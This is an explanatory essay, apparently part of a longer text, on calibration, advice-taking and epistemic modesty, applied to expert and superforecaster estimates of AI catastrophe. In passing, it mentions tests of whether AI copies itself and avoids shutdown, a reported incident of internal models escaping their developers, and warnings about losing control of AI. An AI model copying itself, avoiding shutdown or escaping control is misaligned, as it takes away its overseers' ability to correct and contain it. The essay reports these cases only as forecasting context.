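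Mandel and colleagues gave people six tasks that reveal biases, to test whether clever people see themselves as less biased because they really are. People with higher scores on the reasoning test did resist three of the biases better, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls your estimate towards it. But for five of the six biases, the people who most believed they were less prone to the bias than others were no better at resisting it.

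### Judging the same case twice

Asking a person the same question twice can tell you something about their reliability, even if you don't know the right answer. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year for four years. Each panel tasted 30 wines, and Hodgson hid three samples from the same bottle among them. About 10% of the judges scored identical samples within a single medal group, while another 10% sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. The judges tended to be more consistent about wines they disliked than those they liked.

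Experience did not guarantee consistency. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, few judges at a major competition passed a test that required them to give similar scores to identical wines, and many of those who failed had long careers in the wine industry. They might do better over dinner, since tasting 30 wines in a row is hard on anyone's palate, but competitions award medals based on these tastings.

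For yes/no questions, you can work out how much an inconsistent judge could possibly know. Suppose a judge is right with probability r each time, and the two attempts at a question are independent. The judge gives two different answers if one attempt is right and the other wrong, which has probability

2r(1 − r)

A judge who answers the same questions twice and is right 80% of the time will contradict themselves on 32% of them, and one who is right 70% of the time will do so on 42%. If you contradict yourself on 32% of the questions, you can't be right more than 80% of the time on average. You may be right much less often, because you could repeat the same mistake. If you remember your first answer and stick to it, you will look more consistent than you are.

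You can test your judgment without relying on introspection or a calculator by checking how often you contradict yourself. An editor could put a few old submissions, with the names removed, back into the pile after a year and see how many verdicts change. A low rate wouldn't prove that the editor was right. A high rate would limit how much confidence any single verdict deserved, but it wouldn't show that the editor was less reliable than a colleague, who might do no better on the same test.

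### How much do people listen to advice?

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, coined the term "egocentric discounting" for people's tendency to give too little weight to other people's opinions. In experiments on this tendency, which Yaniv calls "decide-advice-revise", you estimate something, such as the number of calories in an orange, then see someone else's estimate and can change yours. The weight you give the advice is the distance you move as a share of the gap between the two estimates. If you say 50 calories, your adviser says 90 and you change your answer to 62, the weight is 30%.

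Weights of around 30% are common in this research. To see what that costs, suppose that you and your advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors with no tendency to guess too high or too low. Set your typical error at 100 when you ignore all advice. (The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error.)

| How you combine the estimates | Typical error with one adviser | Typical error with eight advisers |
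|---|---|---|
| Ignore the advice | 100 | 100 |
| Give advice a total weight of 30% | 76 | 71 |
| Give everyone, including yourself, equal weight | 71 | 33 |

If you give other opinions a total weight of 30%, you get most of the benefit with one adviser, but with eight your typical error is more than twice as large as it needs to be. According to Yaniv (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them, and he calls the resulting loss of accuracy considerable. The loss would be smaller than in the table if the advisers shared some errors, as people with the same background often do.

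Different habits can also produce the same average weight of 30%. *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample opinions, notes that averaging is usually the most successful strategy but that people combine the estimates only some of the time. Someone who averages in 60% of cases and ignores the advice in the other 40% also has an average weight of 30%. Under the table's assumptions, their typical error with one adviser would be 84, compared with 76 for someone who gives the advice a 30% weight every time.

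Averaging suits these tasks because the answers are quantities. Combining credences requires a different rule, but both rules treat equally reliable people equally, which most people in these experiments don't do.

One explanation of egocentric discounting is that you know the reasons for your own estimate but not for the adviser's. This resembles Kelly's view that the original evidence should keep some weight after a disagreement. But remembering why you said 50 calories doesn't make your estimate more accurate than that of an adviser who also had reasons. The wording of the task also matters. In *Advice taking vs combining opinions* (2024), people discounted other people's estimates substantially less when the researchers called them "advice" instead of "opinions", although the label gave no information about how much the other person knew. Apparently, advice sounded more helpful and so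 more trustworthy.

Discounting advice may be more sensible outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments by taking more advice. But in the rest of their lives, trusting the wrong person can do them serious harm, so a habit of caution might benefit them overall. Another chapter, *Context of advice*, points out that there is no single correct weight to give advice. In many experiments the advisers are experts, so a participant who weights their advice equally with his or her own opinion is still discounting it. Researchers can calculate the right weight in some studies, and participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments gave advice less weight than that.

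The defence is strongest when the adviser is a stranger with something to sell. If you suspect that an adviser is dishonest, you have independent evidence that their estimate is less reliable than yours, so you can discount it without favouring your own estimate just because it is yours. You have no such suspicion about your friend at the restaurant, so a habit you acquired by dealing with salespeople would mislead you there.

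### Do the least skilled people know it?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic greatly overestimated how well they had done. On average, those in the lowest-scoring quarter did better than only 12% of participants but thought they had done better than 62%. The best performers slightly underestimated their rank. Later studies found similar patterns among college debaters and among gun owners answering questions about firearm safety.

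Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that recognising a good answer often takes the same skill as producing one. People with poor grammar can't see their own mistakes, so they think they have done well. If they are right, the people who most need to doubt themselves are the least able to tell that they should.

Critics reply that statistics alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose nobody knows how they did, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, will overestimate themselves by some 50 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by some 20. The graph will look much like Kruger and Dunning's, although the best performers know no more about their rank than the worst.

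Luck in a test can make people seem to overestimate themselves when they haven't. Imagine 100 people who are equally good at logic and know it. Their scores will still differ because some make luckier guesses than others. The 25 with the lowest scores will correctly say that their ability is average, but a researcher who compares this with their scores will think they have overestimated themselves. One remedy is to sort people by their scores on half of the questions and compare their self-ratings with their scores on the other half, so that bad luck in the first half doesn't affect the comparison.

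The criticism shows only that we can't tell from the famous graph whether the worst performers have less insight than everyone else. Other evidence fits Kruger and Dunning's explanation better. When they showed participants other people's answers, the top performers realised that they had done better than they thought, whereas the worst performers learned little from seeing better work. Neither luck nor a general habit of guessing high obviously explains that difference.

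People sometimes cite Kruger and Dunning's research to dismiss an opponent as too incompetent to recognize their own incompetence. They need independent evidence that the opponent is incompetent, because on Kruger and Dunning's account an incompetent person would feel just as entitled to make the same accusation.

### Where people judge themselves well

Researchers in this area often choose tasks on which they expect people to go wrong, so their results don't show how often people are right about ordinary matters, such as whether they have locked the door. People also don't always overrate themselves. Pronin and colleagues mention evidence that people tend to rate themselves below average at telling jokes and programming computers, where failure is hard to miss. Those ratings are inaccurate too, since most people can't be worse than the middle of the group.

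Confidence is some guide to accuracy. In studies like Kruger and Dunning's, people who score higher usually rate themselves higher too, though by much less than the difference in scores would justify. Where people get quick, clear feedback, their confidence can be very accurate. American weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, and when they put the chance of rain at 70%, it rains about 70% of the time. A wine judge normally gets no comparable feedback, because nobody reveals that two of the glasses came from the same bottle.

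Learning about the limits of introspection can help. In another experiment by Pronin and Kugler, students who read an article about these limits before comparing themselves with their classmates showed no blind spot, whereas students who read about something else did. The first group had become more modest about how they compared with others, which is easier than making less biased judgments.

People also have to use the feedback they already have. Pronin describes research in which university students predicted when they would finish projects such as an honours thesis. They were too optimistic about themselves and more accurate about other students, because they thought about how hard they intended to work rather than how long similar work had taken them before. When the researchers told them to think about their past projects, their predictions improved.

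## What do forecasting records show about judgments of AI catastrophe?

Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they soon find out whether it rained. People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Researchers have instead studied how accurate these people are on questions that resolve sooner, and whether people with opposing views change their minds after discussion.

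### A tournament on human extinction

Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people with top records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The experts specialised in various threats to humanity, and about 30 of them worked on AI.

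Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts and wrote out their reasons in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good reasons. Catastrophe meant more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median estimates for AI were as follows.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
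|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it was 200 times as high.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the two groups. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world just as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' under this shared assumption.

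The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But a reader commenting on that post noted that nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, while superforecasters put it at 0.074%. So specialists in both fields considered extinction from the threat they study seven or eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The specialists may know more about the threat, or people who already fear a threat may be more likely to make a career of studying it.

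The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But predicting what colleagues think is a different skill from predicting what will happen, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group.

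Few participants changed their minds, despite four months of discussion and payments for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable AI would also make extreme forecasts only for later decades.

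The format may also have contributed. In comments on the announcement, some participants complained of slow written exchanges with teams of a dozen mostly anonymous people. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

### Eight weeks with the other side's arguments

A smaller project in April and May 2023 gave people with opposing views a better chance to understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the organisers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers found the concerned participants, all specialists, through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read background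 material, wrote forecasts and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that arguments made during the project did not cause their changes.

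The gap is clearer in odds. A credence of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 0.10% is odds of 1 to 999, so the concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics'. At the end, they were still about 208 times as high. Moving a sceptic from 0.10% to 25% would take evidence 333 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The same evidence would move a concerned participant from 25% to above 99%. Evidence that both groups interpret the same way multiplies their odds by the same factor, so it can't reduce the ratio between them.

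The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried hard enough, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years also didn't explain most of the disagreement between the groups. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the organisers calculated that the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

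Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

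The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to many large mammals when humans reached new continents. These starting points work like different priors in the gauge formula. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future.

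One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. So the participants treated other people's opinions as evidence, even though eight weeks with their opponents had hardly changed their own.

### Who was closer on AI progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

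| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. If you treat each group as a single forecaster, any one result favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Treating the four results as independent would raise that to about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence.

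An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, and that superforecasters underestimated the scores the most. Machine learning researchers made better calibrated forecasts in the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

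In climate technology, where progress was slow, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate in AI, where progress was unusually fast.

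Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

The Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried about catastrophe. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risks, including AI, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A modest correlation could still exist, because accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which makes it a rough measure of skill. But the tournament doesn't show that good forecasters dismiss the danger, or that they take it seriously.

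### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. In the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This early success doesn't refute the forecast, but people who expected one within about a year would have given a much higher figure.

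Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts. The panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap. The median superforecaster also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

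The next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
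| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is close to the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, but the panel has different members and the new figure is conditional on rapid progress. The Institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for this question, so it doesn't show whether the old gap has narrowed. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about a milder outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their median was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts.

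Well-known people tend to give higher probabilities in public statements. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend (alignment), agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes his statement that the probability is above 10% within the next decade. That is more than twice the panel's median for 2050 under rapid progress, although it concerns a worse outcome and a shorter period.

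Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects other estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. You can't average these statements, because they describe different outcomes over different periods.

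Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Support for such policies doesn't show how likely researchers think catastrophe is, because someone who put the probability at 1% could still favour them if the stakes seemed high enough.

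### What the numbers mean

A figure such as 10% can stand for different states of mind. Axios notes that inside an AI company it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, and uses a die to show the difference. If you know that one face has a star and three others might, the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. Someone who gives a single number for AI catastrophe doesn't reveal how wide their range is.

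The wording of a question can also change the answer. According to a reader of the tournament report, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee said experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested them.

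*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out another problem, this time with the new panel. One question asked what share of panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid, but the report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. If you are 60% sure that progress will be rapid, and expect nearly everyone to recognise it when it happens, you shouldn't predict that exactly 60% of the panel will say so. The Institute has since corrected its report.

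### Why a track record may not carry over

A decade without extinction would be weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1%, and you think each is equally likely to have the right figure. The first person gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so if humanity survives, your credence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to only about 53%. Extinction would favour the higher figure by 100 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence. Weather forecasters can make thousands of forecasts, so for them small differences like this add up.

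Warning signs may be more informative. In the 2023 project, the sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without any. Some relevant events have already occurred. An August 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was titled "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". Such incidents needn't satisfy the project's cruxes, most of which resolve in 2030. The Institute leaves open how far to trust people about 2100 if they turn out to be right about 2030.

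The groups are also not random samples. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers of the 2023 project chose people because they disagreed, so its medians can't show how common either view is. Hubinger and other researchers inside AI companies can see unreleased models, which gives them an advantage in judging what AI can do. But people who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to go into alignment research, so it isn't surprising that many alignment researchers think so. Axios reports that critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Its reporters find this hard to reconcile with the growing alarm they hear in private.

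Forecasting skill may also be specific to certain questions. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that typically resolve within two years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems now probably match them on short-range questions, but this doesn't give the AI systems a record on catastrophes either. The experts' better forecasts of test scores are evidence that they understood how fast AI was improving. But someone who forecast every test score correctly could still be wrong about the other questions they have to judge to estimate the risk of extinction: whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well governments and companies will respond.

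## How much should a forecaster of AI catastrophe trust their own estimate?

Suppose you study the arguments and conclude that there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while a group who know as much about the subject as you do put it at 1%. The diners could point to how often a calculator had confirmed their sums, but nobody has a record of being right about AI catastrophes. You still have to decide how much weight to give your own estimate, and people who work on AI risk have argued for years about how to do that.

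### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis, who has worked on the risk of catastrophic pandemics, defends a strong form of conciliationism in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He holds that your own conviction should count for no more than any other epistemic peer's, and that you should normally adopt the view of a suitably weighted group of experts. If the experts disagree, you shouldn't be confident of any answer.

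In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After they have discussed all the evidence, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider, Oliver, who knows only these figures and that the two are peers, should be 60% sure. Lewis argues that over thousands of such trees, Oliver would do better by averaging their estimates than by favouring either one. Adam and Beatrice should therefore adopt Oliver's figure too.

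Adam might object that he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already reflects what he made of the leaves. If he averaged it with Beatrice's 40% and then raised the result because of the leaves, he would be counting them twice. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to average two estimates and then move the result back towards their own. It wouldn't apply if Adam noticed something about the leaves that neither figure reflected.

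People who disagree with experts often think they have noticed an argument the experts missed. Lewis suggests adopting the view you expect the experts to hold after hearing it, since they should find it persuasive if it is as strong as you think. If you publish it and they hardly change their minds, you probably overrated it. In the 2023 project on AI risk, neither side changed the other's views much in eight weeks, so by this test both sides had probably overrated their arguments.

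A harder problem is deciding who the experts are. Someone who asked in the early 1940s whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming would probably have heard "no" from specialists in explosives and "yes" from the physicists on the Manhattan Project. A forecaster of AI catastrophe faces a similar choice between AI specialists and superforecasters, whose estimates differ widely. Lewis recommends checking whether members of one group tend to adopt the other group's view after talking to them. He concedes that choosing and weighting the groups can come close to judging the original question yourself.

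### The case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could kill everyone, argued against modesty as a general rule in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He accepts that stock prices are hard to beat, because anyone who spots a mistake in one can make money by correcting it. Many institutions lack such a mechanism, and he thinks outsiders can sometimes spot their mistakes. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose policy some economics bloggers considered badly mistaken.

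No mechanism corrects estimates of AI catastrophe the way trading corrects stock prices. That is a reason to trust a consensus about AI less than a stock price, but not to trust yourself more than the consensus, because nothing has corrected your estimate either.

Yudkowsky's best argument against modesty is that good reasoning uses all the evidence, including the details of how you and a crank reached your opinions. Modesty, as he understands it, means setting aside your particular reasons for trusting your methods, since a crank also trusts his, and asking how reliable people are, on average, when they believe their methods are unusually good. Dreamers often believe they are awake. If a third of all beliefs that one is awake occurred in dreams, and you could use only the fact that you believe you are awake, you would have to think there was a 33% chance that you were dreaming now.

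He adds that modest people make exceptions. He asked a defender of modesty, who replied "Just no," why that person didn't believe in God, as most people do. Lewis answers more fully that he gives theism a credence of about 0.1, because believers mostly get their belief from one another and better informed people tend to be atheists. But he has to use his own judgment to decide that these facts matter.

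Lewis lets you discount a group if you can explain why its members are more likely to be wrong than you are. Yudkowsky's argument works against a rule that forbids you to use what you know about yourself, which Lewis doesn't defend. The two disagree mainly about how often people can give such an explanation. Lewis observes that people who dismiss experts as biased tend not to ask whether they share the bias, or whether the experts' greater knowledge makes up for it. Yudkowsky also warns sloppy reasoners, in his book's chapter *Living in an inadequate world*, "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it".

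Yudkowsky also describes learning to trust someone else's judgment more. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. Salamon wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. Yudkowsky insisted on a carefully written script, which took two months and failed when a group leader tried it. Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded that he was not much better than her at judging which of them was right. After that he became slower to disagree with her. He had good evidence about one person, which he thinks a general rule of modesty lacks.

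### Who counts as a peer?

In 2026, Yudkowsky recalled an earlier argument with Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner had asked why Yudkowsky wasn't moving his estimate at all towards the view of the smart people who expected advanced AI around 2050. Yudkowsky replied that he did not consider those people his epistemic peers.

A conciliationist can accept this reply if Yudkowsky had independent reasons for it. If his only reason was that the others expected AI later than he did, he was bootstrapping. He has since said that he had already taken their arguments into account and that they hadn't understood his. But at least part of that assessment had to rely on the disputed reasoning. Many forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, which counts in his favour on timing, but he couldn't have cited that in the conversation.

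The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who sides with Yudkowsky, thinks defenders of modesty conflate two claims. He accepts that other people's opinions are evidence, but rejects the claim that you must be able to point to specific information they lack before giving your own view more weight than theirs. He argues that once you understand a question and why other people believe what they do about it, the fact that they believe it may give you no further evidence.

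If a colleague says 1% because everyone in the office says 1%, you can ignore the colleague and look at where the figure came from. Mowshowitz also thinks you can sometimes tell that a consensus is wrong in a particular direction even if you can't produce a better estimate from scratch. For example, if you discover that the group forgot to include deliberate misuse of AI, you have a reason to raise its 1% somewhat, but not to replace it with your 20%.

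Mowshowitz is right about the colleague, whose figure isn't a separate judgment. His argument is weaker when applied to people who have thought the question through, because dismissing their reasons as poor would usually violate Christensen's Independence principle.

### Keeping two numbers

People on both sides of the dispute can separate the opinion they would hold if they ignored the fact that others disagreed from the one they hold after taking other people's opinions into account. This practice goes back to 2008. According to *Independent impression*, an entry in a wiki on effective altruism, readers of the blog Overcoming Bias wanted a name for the first kind of opinion, and Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". The second is your all-things-considered credence. You can use another person's arguments in forming an independent impression, but not the fact that they believe the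 conclusion. In the example, your independent impression is 20%, and your all-things-considered credence will be lower.

Hanson pointed out that the distinction between your own impressions and borrowed beliefs is blurred. It isn't clear, for instance, which of the two a fact you looked up in an encyclopedia is. Your 20% estimate may likewise depend on a chart you never checked and an argument you learned from Yudkowsky. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) recommends saying which part of an opinion is your own. For example, you might say that every expert whose writing on AI makes sense to you thinks alignment is hard, but that you haven't worked on it yourself. The part that is your own is then the judgment about whose writing makes sense.

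Keeping two numbers partly answers the worry that conciliationists lose their own view. Elga considers the objection that if you have 99 peers, your own careful thinking should count for more than a hundredth of the total. Zach Barnett's *Six Roles for Inclination* (2024) replies that your thinking doesn't disappear when you defer. Barnett uses "inclination" to mean your own assessment of the evidence, leaving aside other people's opinions.

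Suppose Ash solves a logic problem correctly, and an equally able friend, Jet, makes a mistake and gets the opposite answer. When they compare answers, both drop to a credence of 0.5. But if each then became convinced that the other had only guessed, Ash would return to the right answer and Jet to the wrong one. Jet's inclination toward the wrong answer is therefore still open to criticism, even while both friends have the same credence.

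You can also defend an inclination sincerely without betting on it. Barnett favours one answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, but would probably bet on the other because so many respected philosophers accept it.

This meets Marušić and White's concern about shared inquiry, because you can still argue for 20% from the evidence and answer objections. But it doesn't remove the alienation they describe, because being permitted to report your conclusion isn't enough if you also want to believe it.

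### Combining 20% and 1%

To get an all-things-considered credence, you have to combine the two figures somehow. The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which gives 10.5%. You can also average the logarithms of the odds. A credence of 20% is odds of 1/4, and 1% is odds of 1/99. Averaging their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

√(1/4 × 1/99) ≈ 1/19.9

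These odds correspond to a credence of about 4.8%. You can also give your own figure more than half the weight under either rule.

| Weight on your own 20% | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 2/3 | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| 0.8 | 16.2% | 11.6% |

The pooling rule matters as much as the weight you give yourself. If you average log odds, raising your own weight from a half to two-thirds moves the combined estimate from 4.8% to 7.9%. Keeping equal weights but averaging probabilities moves it from 4.8% to 10.5%. To reach 10.5% by averaging log odds, you would need to give yourself a weight of about 0.76. So two people who weight everyone equally but use different pooling rules can end up further apart than two people who disagree about how much to trust themselves.

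The rules treat very low estimates differently. If the group had said 0.001% instead of 1%, averaging the probabilities would give 10.0% instead of 10.5%, but averaging the log odds would give about 0.16% instead of 4.8%. Averaging log odds therefore gives a confident group more influence, which is a mistake if the group is overconfident.

Which rule is better depends on why you and the group disagree. You might think that one of you has roughly the right picture of the world, but be unable to tell which. If the right figure is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, the probability of catastrophe is 10.5%. Or you might think that you both weighed the same considerations and made random errors, each as likely to double the odds as to halve them. Averaging log odds then cancels the errors out better. But if you still think the right odds are equally likely to be twice or half the result, your credence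 should be about 5.8%, the average of the probabilities those odds imply. The participants in the 2023 project disagreed mainly about worldview, which is some reason to average probabilities.

Neither average is reliable when people have different evidence. Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney, in which someone tosses two coins and shows one to you and the other to a friend. You each see heads, so you each say there is a 50% chance that both landed heads. Once you hear each other's figures, you can both be certain that they did, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the group's estimate is based on before averaging it with their own.

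### Choosing the weight

Statistics gives a rule for the weight in a simple case. Suppose you and another person each estimate a quantity, neither of you tends to guess too high or too low, and your errors are independent. The error variance of an estimate is its average squared error. To make the combined estimate as accurate as possible, weight each estimate by the inverse of its error variance:

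your weight = (1/your variance) / (1/your variance + 1/their variance)

If your typical error is half the other person's, your variance is a quarter of theirs, and your estimate should get a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If your typical errors are equal, the weight should be 0.5. The next table gives the error variance of the combined estimate for different weights, with your variance set at 1.

| Weight on yourself | You are equals | Your typical error is half theirs | Your typical error is twice theirs |
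|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 (ignoring them) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If you wrongly think you are twice as accurate as an equal, you will give your own estimate a weight of 0.8 and get an error variance of 0.68. Equal weighting would give 0.5, and ignoring the other person would give 1. The mistake is worse if the other person is actually twice as accurate as you, because you get a variance of 0.65 when the correct weight of 0.2 on your own estimate would give 0.2. Equal weighting does worse than relying on yourself alone only if the other person's variance is more than three times yours, which means their typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large.

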